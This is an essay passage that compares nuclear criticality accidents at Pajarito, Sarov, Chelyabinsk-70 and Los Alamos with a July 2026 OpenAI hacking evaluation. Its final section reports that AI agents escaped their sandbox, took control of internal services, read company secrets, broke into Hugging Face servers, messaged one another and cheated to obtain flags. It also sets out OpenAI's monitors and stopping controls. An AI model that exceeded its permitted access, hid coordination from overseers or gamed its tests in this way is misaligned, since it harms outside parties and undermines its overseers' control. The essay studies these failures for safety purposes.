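
That second accident came on 12 February 1957. Operators had moved a large mass of graphite and polyethylene close to the sphere to irradiate the material. They were aiming for about 80 cents above critical, but the material reflected more neutrons than they had allowed for or slumped towards the sphere. The burst produced 1.2 × 10¹⁷ fissions, 12 times the normal number. The uranium warped and oxidised badly, and its centre came close to melting. Neutron reflection had surprised experienced people, as it had with Wilson's visitor and his wooden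 table, but this time they were in another building and none of them received a significant dose.

### Excursions without casualties

Geer and colleagues list eight accidental prompt-critical excursions at Pajarito between 1951 and 1967.

| Date | Assembly | Fissions | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1951 | Two cylinders in water | 1.0 × 10¹⁷ | Slight oxidation |
| April 1952 | Jemima, stacked plates | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | None |
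| February 1954 | Lady Godiva | 5.6 × 10¹⁶ | Slight warping |
| July 1956 | Uranium foils in graphite | 3.2 × 10¹⁶ | None |
| February 1957 | Lady Godiva | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | Warping, oxidation, centre near melting |
| June 1960 | Reflected uranium cylinder | 6 × 10¹⁶ | Trivial |
| December 1962 | Rocket reactor mock-up | 3 × 10¹⁶ | None |
| May 1967 | Rocket reactor mock-up | 4.1 × 10¹⁶ | None |

Each of these excursions produced more fissions than Daghlian's accident or Slotin's. Remote control had not prevented them, but it kept people away from them, so the only radiation doses came when people went back into the kivas afterwards. Those doses were within the permitted limits.

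Excursions became rarer relative to the amount of work done. The group estimated that it had started its machines 60,000 to 70,000 times by 1969, or about 8,000 times for each accident. The hand experiments of 1945 and 1946 had led to two fatal accidents in hundreds of attempts. But this comparison overstates the improvement, because many of the later starts were repeat runs of machines whose behaviour the crew already knew, while most of the hand experiments involved something new.

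The rules allowed for some accidents. The 1962 regulations state that the laboratory must accept a higher risk to property when the area is empty, and they reserve the widest safety margins for when people are present.

A Soviet accident on 9 April 1953 followed the same pattern. An operator at Sarov, a weapons laboratory, was working alone, against regulations, on a remotely operated plutonium assembly. He fitted stops 5 millimetres thick instead of the planned 10, so the parts came too close together. The assembly produced about 10¹⁶ fissions, the same as in Daghlian's accident, and some of the plutonium melted. From the control room next door, the operator pressed a button that lowered the assembly and ended the excursion. McLaughlin and colleagues report that he received only 1 rad and his supervisor 1.6, when they went in to look about two hours later. The investigators faulted both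 the operator and the machine, which had no fast shutdown, and the laboratory dismantled it.

He had broken two rules, but the separation still protected him. Separation works only while people stay away from the assembly, and experienced experimenters later died after breaking such rules with an assembly within reach.

In 1983 Paxton wrote that remote operations at Pajarito had caused no death or disabling radiation injury in 35 years. He had run the group for much of that time and may have been inclined to present its record favorably, but a death would have been hard to hide, and the group published detailed accounts of its excursions.

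### What it cost

The accidents themselves cost little. Repairing Lady Godiva in 1954 cost about $600, and the 1957 accident cost $2,400. Geer and colleagues add $200 for investigating each of the eight accidents, for a total of $4,600 over 21 years, or about $220 a year. They put this at 0.02 percent of the operation's worth, which implies a value of about $1.1 million a year. These figures leave out the price of the buildings, the machines and the land kept empty around them, which must have been far higher.

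Remote control also slowed the laboratory's work. Although the laboratory rushed to finish the building, the first remote measurements came eleven months after Slotin's accident. Topsy became the first assembly to go critical at the new site about 18 months after those measurements. Each run then took longer than stacking bricks by hand, because the crew had to clear the area, test the monitors and close the assembly in stages. By the early 1950s the kiva was so busy that the group worked three shifts a day, and Paxton presumed that this made the experimenters less alert.

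The wartime sense of urgency may have persisted after the hand experiments ended, and some people at the site suspected that it had contributed to the accidents of 1951 to 1957. In 1959 the group set up a safety committee, partly to discourage what its members called "slapdash operations". Geer and colleagues found little improvement over the next few years, then only one accident in the six years before their report. With so few accidents, the drop could easily be due to chance.

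In return for the delay, the laboratory could use a machine to repeat the same closure many times with almost no variation. The machine could also take an assembly all the way to critical and hold it there while the crew made measurements. Topsy gave weapon designers the first detailed data on fast-neutron chain reactions in an assembly simple enough to calculate.

### Accidents in processing plants

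Factories that dissolve, purify and shape uranium and plutonium face a different problem because their workers have to be near the material. Nobody there wants to reach the critical point, so most plants rely on staying well below it. McLaughlin and colleagues count 22 criticality accidents in such plants between 1953 and 1999: 13 in Russia, seven in the United States, and one each in Britain and Japan.

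Plants that processed fissile material had no criticality accidents for about the first decade of large-scale work. Around 1960 there was roughly one a year in both Russia and the United States, and from the mid-1960s the rate fell to about one every ten years. *A Review of Criticality Accidents* lists 15 such accidents in the two countries between 1957 and 1965, and only four in the following 34 years.

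None of the 22 accidents had a single cause, and equipment failure played at most a minor part. The reviewers, who came from both countries, found human error in every case and assigned some responsibility to supervisors, senior managers and regulators. Two accidents happened because someone relayed a measurement incorrectly by telephone. In at least one fatal accident, a supervisor was trying to bring a process back within limits before management found out.

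The accident at Tokaimura in Japan on 30 September 1999 shows how such causes combine. Three workers were preparing uranium solution for an experimental reactor. The approved procedure used tall, narrow columns, in which the solution could not go critical because too many neutrons escaped through the sides. But the drain under the columns was only about 10 centimetres above the floor, which made it awkward to fill containers. The workers instead poured the solution by hand through a funnel into a wide tank. The solution went critical when they added the seventh batch. The reaction continued for nearly 20 hours, and two of the three workers died.

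The workers had broken the rules, but their company had already departed from its licence by having them dissolve uranium in buckets, which saved about an hour. According to the licence, a criticality accident was not credible, so the plant had no alarm designed for one and no plan for stopping the reaction. Nobody had taught the workers that the choice of vessel could determine whether 45 litres was safe or deadly.

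The written standards that appeared in the 1960s may explain some of the fall in accidents, but several other things changed at about the same time, and the accident record does not let us separate the effects. Plants hired specialists whose only job was to prevent criticality. Managers paid more attention. Physicists published tables of critical masses, many of them from experiments like those at Pajarito. Plants also replaced wide tanks with narrow ones. In Russia, nearly all vessels had an unsafe shape before the first accident there, and by 1968 more than 95 percent had a safe one. Narrow vessels protect even workers who have never read a standard, so this change may have mattered as much as any rule.

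The counts are also small and are not adjusted for how much material the plants handled. Production grew very quickly in the late 1950s, which could explain much of the rise in accidents. McLaughlin and colleagues attribute the later fall to a combination of causes, and the evidence does not support a more specific explanation.

The effect of separating people from the material is much easier to see, because it shows up within individual accidents. In plants where a shield stood between the workers and the process, no criticality accident gave anyone more than the permitted occupational dose. Two Los Alamos accidents of similar size, less than two years apart, also illustrate the effect of separation. Lady Godiva's last excursion, in February 1957, produced 1.2 × 10¹⁷ fissions with nobody nearby. In December 1958, a tank of plutonium solution in the laboratory's processing plant produced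 1.5 × 10¹⁷ fissions and killed a worker standing beside it.

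## Experts killed after the rules existed: Chelyabinsk-70 in 1968 and Sarov in 1997

Remote control protects people only while a machine does the dangerous work. At Los Alamos and at the Soviet weapons laboratories, machines brought the halves of an assembly together, but people still had to build each half, adjust the machine and set up the next run. McLaughlin and colleagues describe 15 accidents with bare or reflected metal assemblies between 1945 and 1997. In ten of them, everyone was at a distance or behind shielding, and nobody received a significant dose. In the other five, someone was standing beside the assembly. Daghlian's accident, Slotin's, and two in Russia, in 1968 and 1997, were fatal. The fifth, also in Russia, gave two people radiation sickness. In all three Russian accidents, experienced specialists broke written rules that covered the work.

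### Two accidents at Sarov, ten years apart

The operator who fitted the wrong stops at Sarov in 1953 was in the next room when the plutonium began to melt, so the excursion itself did not harm him. The laboratory replaced the machine with others that had a fast scram.

On 11 March 1963, the facility chief and the operations engineer at Sarov were working on a different machine, which had both a scram and a control room behind concrete. The rules allowed it to hold only assemblies that staff had already tested on another machine in the same building. Two days earlier, the two had skipped that test, built an assembly of about 17 kilograms of plutonium in a lithium deuteride reflector, and run an approach to critical with it. They then left it in place while they adjusted the lift mechanism by hand with unauthorised attachments, and the assembly closed.

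They saw a flash and went straight to the control room, where the chief pressed the button that lowered the table. The automatic scram had not fired because the detectors meant to trigger it were not operating.

This excursion produced about 5 × 10¹⁵ fissions, half as many as in 1953, and left the plutonium undamaged. But the chief received about 370 rem and the engineer about 550. Both eventually went back to work; the chief lived for another 26 years, and the engineer was still alive 36 years later. Fifteen days after their accident, an assembly in a shielded vault at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California had an excursion about 75 times larger. About 15 kilograms of uranium burned and another 10 melted, but nobody received more than 0.12 rem.

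### A second run on a Friday evening

Chelyabinsk-70 was the second Soviet weapons laboratory, in the southern Urals. On Friday, 5 April 1968, two specialists there spent the day working with an assembly on a vertical lift machine. The assembly was a hollow sphere of 47.7 kilograms of enriched uranium, with a thick reflector of natural uranium in two halves. They stayed after hours to build a second version. They planned only one change, adding a solid polyethylene ball, 11 centimetres across, to fill the cavity in the core. The senior specialist, who had written the procedure for the evening, expected the ball to have little effect.

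The upper half of the reflector weighed 308 kilograms, and the crew had no way to lower it by remote control. The senior man worked an overhead hoist from 1.7 metres away. His junior colleague stood half a metre from the centre of the assembly with both hands on the reflector, guiding it down. Just before it touched the core, there was a flash and a wave of heat.

The assembly produced about 6 × 10¹⁶ fissions, 20 times as many as in Slotin's accident. The junior specialist received 2,000 to 4,000 rem and died three days later. The senior specialist received 500 to 1,000 rem and lived for 54 days. He worked out both doses and wrote in his log that the polyethylene's contribution had "exceeded the expected magnitude".

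McLaughlin and colleagues report that the investigators instead identified the position of the lower half of the reflector as the primary cause. The machine could raise this half 120 millimetres from its lower stop, until it touched the core. During work on the assembly, it was supposed to sit 20 millimetres above the stop, leaving a gap of 100 millimetres. The two men had not moved it back after the daytime run, so the gap was only 30 millimetres.

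With so little margin left, they had almost no time to react. The upper half of the reflector was coming down at about 100 millimetres a second and adding about 40 dollars of reactivity a second, 800 times the limit at Los Alamos. At that rate, the assembly went from critical to prompt critical in a fortieth of a second, while the reflector moved 2.5 millimetres.

An instrument that would have warned the men of the rising multiplication had been off since the end of the daytime run, though it might not have saved them even if it had been on. When reactivity rises by 40 dollars a second, an assembly goes from a multiplication of 10 to critical in under half a second. The rate would have been lower when the reflector was farther away, so the warning would have come somewhat earlier, but the men could have used it only if they had been lowering the reflector much more slowly. A separate emergency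 system was on, and it ended the excursion by dropping the lower half of the reflector once the power reached the kilowatt level, but this was too late to help either man.

### The rule about unmeasured systems

The senior specialist had disregarded a basic rule of the work: "Every unmeasured system is assumed to be critical." An experimenter may be fairly sure from experience or a calculation that a new assembly is subcritical, but must still treat it as one that could go critical as the parts come together, and nobody should be beside it when they do. This applies until someone has measured the assembly by starting with the parts far apart and closing the gap from the control room.

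The two men had measurements for the hollow core, but not for a core filled with polyethylene, which slows neutrons. Wood, water and plastic had already surprised experienced people at Los Alamos in the same way. It was reasonable for the senior man to have an estimate, but the rule existed so that nobody's life would depend on one.

The rule can't forbid touching an unmeasured assembly, because someone has to put the parts in place before anyone can measure them. The 100-millimetre gap was meant to keep the assembly safely subcritical while the men lowered the top half. They could then have left the room, raised the lower half by remote control and found out what the polyethylene did.

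The procedures also required a third specialist in the control room and a health physicist on hand, but the control room was empty and nobody had told the health physicist about the evening run. The decision to fit in one more run after hours accounts for nearly all of the gaps in protection. The colleagues were absent, and the instrument and the reflector were as the daytime run had left them. The men had several layers of protection on paper, but these were not independent, because one hurried decision could remove them together.

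Both men had theatre tickets for that evening. The investigators blamed overconfidence and haste, but also faulted managers and health physics staff for insufficient control. The second finding matters because two qualified people had been able to start a dangerous experiment without needing anyone else's agreement.

### One wrong digit at Sarov

By 1997 Sarov had a better machine, with a fast scram and a control room behind about three metres of concrete. The man who died there, A. N. Zakharov, was 41 and had carried out several hundred such experiments. *Evaluation of the 17 June 1997 Criticality Accident at Arzamas-16* (Klein, 1998), which uses the town's Soviet code name, reports that he had 20 years' experience of this work.

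On the morning of 17 June Zakharov was alone in the experimental hall, although the rules required a supervisor to be there, and he had not completed the paperwork. He was rebuilding an assembly that colleagues had run successfully in 1972. It was a ball of enriched uranium, 167 millimetres across and weighing about 44 kilograms, inside a copper reflector. The 1972 logbook gave the outside diameter of the copper as 205 millimetres, but he copied it down as 265.

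The laboratory kept its copper as sets of nesting half-shells, and the largest he could find made the reflector 258 millimetres across. The lower half of the copper was therefore about 45 millimetres thick instead of 19. He built it on the machine's table, set the whole uranium core in it and began on the upper half. The first upper shell, 8 millimetres thick, slipped from his gloved hand and fell onto the core. The assembly went to about 6.5 cents above prompt critical.

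Zakharov saw a flash, left the hall, closed the doors and told his colleagues he thought the dose would kill him. He died 66 hours after the accident. *The Criticality Accident in Sarov* (2001), a review by the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, gives the neutron dose to his chest as 4,500 rad. The average over his whole body was about 1,400 rad, and his hands received more than 100,000 rad.

The scram fired but had no effect on the chain reaction. It worked by dropping the table, which would separate the lower part of an assembly from an upper part on a fixed stand. But the core, the thick lower reflector and the fallen shell were all on the table, so they dropped together. The scram's designers had planned for an accident during the final closure, but this one happened during construction.

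The first burst ended within moments as the metal heated and expanded. Estimates of its size range from 4 × 10¹⁵ fissions, in McLaughlin and colleagues, to 2 × 10¹⁶, in the IAEA's review. The assembly then settled into a steady reaction, because any cooling shrank the metal and raised the power, while any warming lowered it. It ran at about 480 watts for six and a half days and produced around 10¹⁹ fissions in total. Los Alamos had used the same figure for its worst case, though its analysts had imagined all the fissions happening at once.

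At 3.5 metres from the assembly, a person would have received a lethal dose within a couple of hours, so nobody could go in and take it apart. Specialists considered cutting it up or using a controlled explosion. Instead, they used a robot to clear other nuclear material out of the hall and hung a suction device from the overhead crane. As the device came down over the copper, it reflected neutrons and the count rose fourfold. Once the suction took hold, the crane lifted most of the assembly away. This stopped the reaction in the early hours of 24 June, and nobody else was hurt.

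The senior specialist at Chelyabinsk-70 knew that his assembly was new and guessed at the effect, whereas Zakharov believed that he was repeating a measured system. The rule about unmeasured systems gave him no reason to stop, because it protects only people who realise that something has changed.

The error might have been caught if a supervisor had been present and the paperwork had been done. A second person checking the logbook could have seen that 265 should be 205. Anyone who calculated k from the wrong figure would have found that the finished assembly would be far above critical. He also could not find copper shells big enough to match his notes, but an expert working alone on a job he thought he knew could explain that clue away.

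### A photograph at Los Alamos

The same kind of lapse can happen without an excursion. On 11 August 2011, a worker in the Los Alamos plutonium building wanted a picture of eight newly cast plutonium rods. The rods were in separate canisters at two marked locations in a glovebox, a sealed cabinet with gloves built into its wall. He took them out of the canisters and put all eight together, propping some of them up with a loose angle-iron bar meant to keep the two locations apart. These actions broke three of the controls that the safety analysis relied on. Center for Public Integrity's *A near-disaster at a federal nuclear weapons laboratory takes a hidden toll* (2017) puts the mass at about 25 percent over the limit.

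Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Occurrence Report* (2011) records that he was certified to handle fissile material but was not authorised to use that glovebox. He saw the posted limits but did not read them. He usually handled tiny quantities in other gloveboxes and had never seen such a bar before. There was no hurry, because the rods were due to stay there for at least a month.

A colleague came in, recognised the problem and told him to put the rods back. This was also a mistake. Hands reflect neutrons and a hasty move can make things worse, so the rules require workers to stop, move at least 15 feet away and call a specialist. The specialists, who had to walk ten minutes to a parking garage and then look for their car, took most of an hour to arrive.

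"Near-disaster" is probably too strong. A posted limit is well below the critical mass, so exceeding it by a quarter does not mean the rods were about to go critical. According to the Center's own caption, that would have taken a few more rods. The laboratory filed the event as a "management concern", which seems too mild for an incident in which two certified people broke both the limits and the rules for responding. Federal safety inspectors Broderick and Davis (2011) use the word "troubling" in *Los Alamos Report for Week Ending December 23, 2011*.

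The laboratory responded with a tougher certification, including an exam, a practical test and an oral board. It then lost most of the people who set criticality limits. Winokur (2013), a letter and staff review from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal watchdog, counts two full-time and two part-time qualified criticality analysts, plus three part-time subcontractors. The laboratory needed 17. Operators usually worked from posted signs instead of written procedures. The laboratory had 16 violations of criticality limits in 2011, 15 in 2012 and 15 in the first half of 2013. The reviewers suspected the effect of the retraining was wearing off.

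On 27 June 2013 the director halted the building's programme work. The Center for Public Integrity traces the halt to the photograph, saying that it led safety staff to leave in anger. NNSA (2013), a status report by the federal agency that owns the laboratory, gives broader causes, including weak commitment by management and unclear responsibilities. The two accounts are compatible, but the official one explains more, since federal reviewers had already found the programme deficient in 2005. The laboratory restarted activities one at a time, and parts of the building were still idle nearly four years later.

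In August 2017 a casting crew skipped a mandatory checklist and put a plutonium shell where there was already other plutonium metal. Federal officials said there was no risk of a chain reaction, according to O'Neill's *NNSA*. A federal review in 2021 found remaining deficiencies but no credible risk of an accident, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2021).

The violations inspectors described in 2026 were small. DNFSB's *Los Alamos Activity Report for the Week Ending February 27, 2026* (2026) describes toolboxes, buckets and carts that could have collected too much leaking liquid. Workers removed them or drilled holes in them. In May, workers in training found containers totalling 6.62 litres in a glovebox where the limit was 6.6, and one container of 2.84 litres where the limit was 2.2. Earlier inspections had missed this for about two months. The laboratory rated both cases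 at the lowest level of seriousness.

Supervision looks less secure. DNFSB's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Resident Inspectors Activity Report* (2026) says the federal field office has about 75 percent of its planned staff, and more departures are expected while the pace of work rises. The safety board has lost its quorum, and its acting chair left in early 2026, according to Exchange Monitor's *Weapons Complex Monitor Vol. 37 No. 03*.

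### What procedures do when people build the assembly

| | Check before the parts came together | Required people | Automatic shutdown | People at a distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarov, 1953 | Wrong stops fitted | Operator alone | No fast scram | Yes | Core damaged, no serious dose |
| Sarov, 1963 | Required test skipped | Both operators present | Detectors not operating | No | Two people gravely irradiated |
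| Chelyabinsk-70, 1968 | Polyethylene never measured, reflector too high | Control room empty, no health physicist | Fired too late; warning instrument off | No | Two deaths |
| Sarov, 1997 | Reflector size miscopied | Expert alone | Fired without effect | No | One death |
| Los Alamos, 2011 | Posted limits not read | Authorised engineer not yet there | Not relevant | No | Limit exceeded, no excursion |

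A check was missing in every case. People were at a distance in only one of the four excursions, the one in 1953, and it was the only one without a serious dose. In 2011, the margin built into the limit protected people, as distance had in 1953.

Procedures make errors rarer. A list of accidents understates this benefit because it leaves out all the runs in which a second person spotted a wrong number or someone stopped after looking at a plot. Zakharov's several hundred earlier experiments presumably include some of those runs. But procedures do little to limit the harm when someone makes an error anyway. Training is limited too. It made sense for the worker who moved the plutonium rods, because he had misunderstood what kept them safe, but it had less to offer the Russian specialists, who knew their rules well.

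The IAEA noted that the rules and engineering at Sarov had reportedly been considered adequate. Since nobody can be certain that people will follow procedures, it recommended effective engineering controls and, where practicable, automation. At Chelyabinsk-70, such a control could have been fairly simple. A hoist that ran only with the lower reflector down and the counter on would have stopped the evening run.

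No such switch would have detected the wrong copper. A limit on how close to critical people may work by hand would have been more useful. Los Alamos allowed hand work only up to a multiplication of 10. Lady Godiva, a bare sphere of similar uranium, was critical at about 54 kilograms, so by the Los Alamos rule of thumb Zakharov's core had a k of roughly 0.93 and a multiplication of about 14 before he added any copper. The limit would therefore have barred him from standing beside the complete core.

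The core came in half-shells, so he could have built it as two halves. By the same rule of thumb, half the uranium multiplies neutrons about four times without a reflector. Unless an experiment needs a core in one piece, as some may, people can assemble each half by hand and use the machine to join them. A dropped shell or a wrong digit would then be far less likely to kill anyone, because the assembly would go critical only after everyone had left the room.

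## The OpenAI cybersecurity evaluations of July 2026

The specialists at Sarov and Chelyabinsk-70 died in tests they had set up themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, lost control of a test of its models' hacking ability. Nobody was physically hurt, but much of the damage fell on a company that had no part in the test, Hugging Face, which runs an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

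### What OpenAI was measuring

The test was ExploitGym, a dangerous-capability evaluation with 898 tasks. In each task, the model must find a flaw in a piece of software and exploit it to retrieve a hidden answer, called a flag. OpenAI explains in a technical report of 26 August that it runs such tests to learn how capable a model is and what safeguards it needs before release. A developer that underestimates a model's hacking ability may give the public a tool for breaking into computers.

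The models customers use come with classifiers, separate programs that detect and block requests for dangerous hacking. A blocked model would fail ExploitGym however skilled it was, so OpenAI switched the classifiers off. In some runs, it also let the models reason for far longer than its public products allow, to find out the most they could do.

OpenAI relied on sandboxes to contain the models. Sandboxes are isolated virtual computers that limit what a model can run and reach. In its first public statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) called the test environment "highly isolated". The models had no direct connection to the internet and could install software packages only through a service that OpenAI hosted. Many copies of each model ran at once as agents, which can use tools and work for long periods. OpenAI intended these agents to work separately.

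OpenAI tested two models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use in a version with full safeguards. The other, which caused most of the trouble, was a research model of about the same size that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never planned to release.

OpenAI omitted more safeguards than it needed to for the measurement. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), a shorter account published the same day as the technical report, names two other missing safeguards. One was the instructions and controls that steer the models customers use away from harmful actions. The other was monitoring of the models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs and most of its staff's coding agents this way, but not these evaluations.

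Monitors only watch, so they would not have changed any model's score. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that they use roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work they monitor. The case for keeping the instructions is less clear. In experiments after the incident, the full customer set-up reduced the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task by a factor of more than 100. But a model instructed to be careful may also hold back on the task itself, which would spoil the measurement.

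### The decisions, from late May to 21 July

In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the internet without permission and exchanging messages with other agents it should have had no contact with.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity in the research network. The staff on call traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were passing messages through a shared internal service. They advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI's report gives no reason for it. A hacking test is bound to produce activity that looks like hacking, so the staff may have taken the alert as a sign that the test was working. OpenAI describes what followed as the first known case of its kind, so they also had no precedent.

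The agents used the shared service so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. The next day, responders opened a security incident and discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, closed the flaws they knew about and rebuilt it. One of OpenAI's two accounts dates the rebuilt service's return to 6 July, and the other to 8 July. According to the technical report, the cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

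The restart is harder to defend than the decision of 27 June. By then OpenAI's staff knew that agents had seized part of the company's network. They repaired the software but put the same research model back on the same test, still without monitoring its reasoning. The leaders of the response did not understand the significance of the messages between agents, although the team in May and the on-call staff in June had seen them. The leaders seem to have treated the episode as a software fault, when it was also evidence of how the model behaved.

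Within about a day of the restart, the models had got out of the test environment, and over the following days they broke into outside systems, including Hugging Face's. The intrusion at Hugging Face began on 11 July. The company's security team detected and stopped it, and Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, before anyone had connected it to OpenAI. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

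OpenAI's security tool raised another alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, which at first showed no link to Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. By then, agents had gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster and read 956 of the company's stored secrets, such as keys and passwords for internal systems. This happened at 14:43, according to the log, so stopping the runs within two and a half hours of the alert would probably have prevented it.

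On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them in response to the breach of its own systems. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

The first break-in at Hugging Face came two weeks after the alert of 27 June. Stopping the run in June would have meant losing some test results and perhaps a few days. Letting it continue eventually delayed OpenAI's training by weeks, much as the flooded uranium at Los Alamos in 1945 had held up every other experiment. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but writes in the shorter account that they "should have". The stronger wording is fairer, at least for July, when it was clear without hindsight that the models were attacking the systems around them.

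OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This estimate probably overstates how well the monitoring would catch a new kind of misbehaviour, because OpenAI improved its monitors by studying this incident. A page is also useful only if someone acts on it, and the staff who received the June alert let the run continue.

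### The harm

| | What the models reached | What escaped harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Ran commands on 41 production servers, with full control of at least one; downloaded four private code repositories; obtained credentials and some internal data | A change to one private repository never reached the company's products |
| OpenAI | Read 956 stored secrets; gained administrator control of a research cluster | Customer data, and the working of its products |
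| Other services | Used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four services | No sign of wider damage to these services |

The models also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company, though Modal confirmed that its own platform was not compromised. The models copied some of Hugging Face's private data into public datasets. The 956 secrets belonged to OpenAI, not Hugging Face, and included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, which could have been very useful to an intruder who wanted to hide.

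The agents were looking for answers to the test, which may be why they did so little lasting damage. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Whoever controls production servers can usually delete data or shut down a service, so the damage in July is a poor guide to how much harm a model with other aims could have done with the same access.

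Hugging Face still had to contain an attack on its servers, replace its credentials and reconstruct what had happened. It had never agreed to take part in the test and had no chance to prepare for it.

### The 198 tasks that no model had solved

The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had answered correctly before the incident. These 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

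ExploitGym had said that some of its tasks might be impossible, but the agents rarely gave up on them. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to try something outside the rules, and OpenAI had allowed some agents a very large amount of reasoning.

Leaving out all 198 tasks would have made the test safer but less informative, because a new model shows most clearly that it is better than its predecessors by solving something they could not. Impossible tasks can't provide that evidence, so OpenAI could have kept only the unsolved tasks for which a human expert had confirmed a solution. It could also have limited how long an agent worked on any task, or given agents an acceptable way to report that they were stuck. OpenAI says it is now training models to stop or ask for clarification when a task is broken.

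The agents gained nothing from the intrusion. Most of them had already obtained the right flag by cheating. They had read that ExploitGym also checks how a model finds its answer, so they kept looking for a solution that would pass this check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so it would have counted a stolen flag as a success. The scores would therefore have been unreliable even if the agents had never left the sandbox.

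Earlier training also contributed to this behaviour. OpenAI found that some training tasks had been faulty, with tools missing or not working, and that the model sometimes earned a reward for getting round the problem by improper means. Such behaviour became more common over one of the training runs that produced the research model. Some agents recognised that others were attacking a real company and refused to join in, but their refusals did not stop the rest. So many copies were running that only some of them had to take part for the breach to happen.

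### Anthropic and Meta

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had also hacked real-world systems during tests before release. These cases may have been less serious than OpenAI's. But three developers with separate staff and test environments had all let models reach systems that belonged to others, which makes it hard to blame July's events on one on-call decision or one piece of faulty software.

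OpenAI's models got into at least one outside organisation besides Hugging Face. The company now publishes cases of misbehaviour by its models, and in one of them a model in training got past the access controls of a government statistics website and took data.

### What OpenAI changed

By 23 July OpenAI had shut down its work with the research model and closely related models, and had locked away their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and anything derived from it. It had missed one version, which it found and shut down on 29 July.

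In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. The Hugging Face incident was one reason. Another was early evidence that Astra, OpenAI's next major model, might cross the company's highest capability threshold for hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra crossed it.

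A new rule for alerts addresses the mistake of 27 June, when the run continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. If monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The new arrangements soon failed in part. On 20 September, an agent in training gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's safety rules. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began looking into it three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated, and added two independent layers of blocking.

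Detection was much faster than in July, when the models had been reaching the internet for 11 days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop them. Staff response time had improved much less, from five and a half hours to about two and a half. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, staff took far longer than it allowed.

| | During the July tests | By late November |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | No direct connection | None during frontier training, with several layers of blocking |
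| Monitoring of reasoning | Not applied to these tests | All research use of frontier models |
| Serious alert that staff cannot explain | Run could continue | Staff expected to pause it within 30 minutes |
| Stopping a job | Runs began to stop 5.5 hours after the alert | Output ends within 35 seconds of a decision to stop |
| Moving a model to the next stage | Strongest safeguards reserved for released models | Safety review before staff use and again before release |

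On 23 October, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported the ban on internet access. OpenAI now regularly has its strongest models try to break out of the sandboxes so that staff can find weaknesses first. If monitoring shows that a model has reached the internet anyway, the system automatically stops the job.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system that produces the 35-second halt. The system tracks all the work models do on the company's research computers and can cut off their output, even if an experiment has no stop function of its own. Output also stops if the system itself fails. The same principle applied at Pajarito, where a loss of power had to leave the machines in a safe state.

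The 35 seconds start at the decision to stop, and in both July and September most of the delay seems to have come before that decision. A faster switch doesn't help while staff are still working out what an alert means. The automatic stop probably matters more because it needs no human decision, but it works only for events that OpenAI has anticipated and can recognise reliably.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. The ban on internet access ends at the second stage, when the model leaves the sandbox and can reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. From then on, the company relies mainly on the model's own good behaviour, on classifiers and on monitoring. The review before that stage therefore matters a great deal, but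 most of the evidence for it comes from tests that the model may recognise as tests.

OpenAI also wants written safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, sets the eventual standard as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Other safety-critical industries already rely on safety cases. OpenAI admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. Even a rough safety case might have helped on 7 July. Someone would have had to write down why it was safe to restart the test, and "we have fixed the flaws we know about" would have looked like a weak argument.

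Outsiders have also gained more access. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated the models' behaviour after the incident and published their own findings in August. That month OpenAI also said it intended to involve external organisations as its approach to safeguards developed. According to 日本時事新聞, third parties test the company's most capable models before public release. Tests at that stage would have missed the research model, which OpenAI never meant to release. An outside assessor working inside the company in May might have recognised the importance of what the internal team saw, but that would have helped only if someone with the power to stop the run had listened.

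### A warning shot

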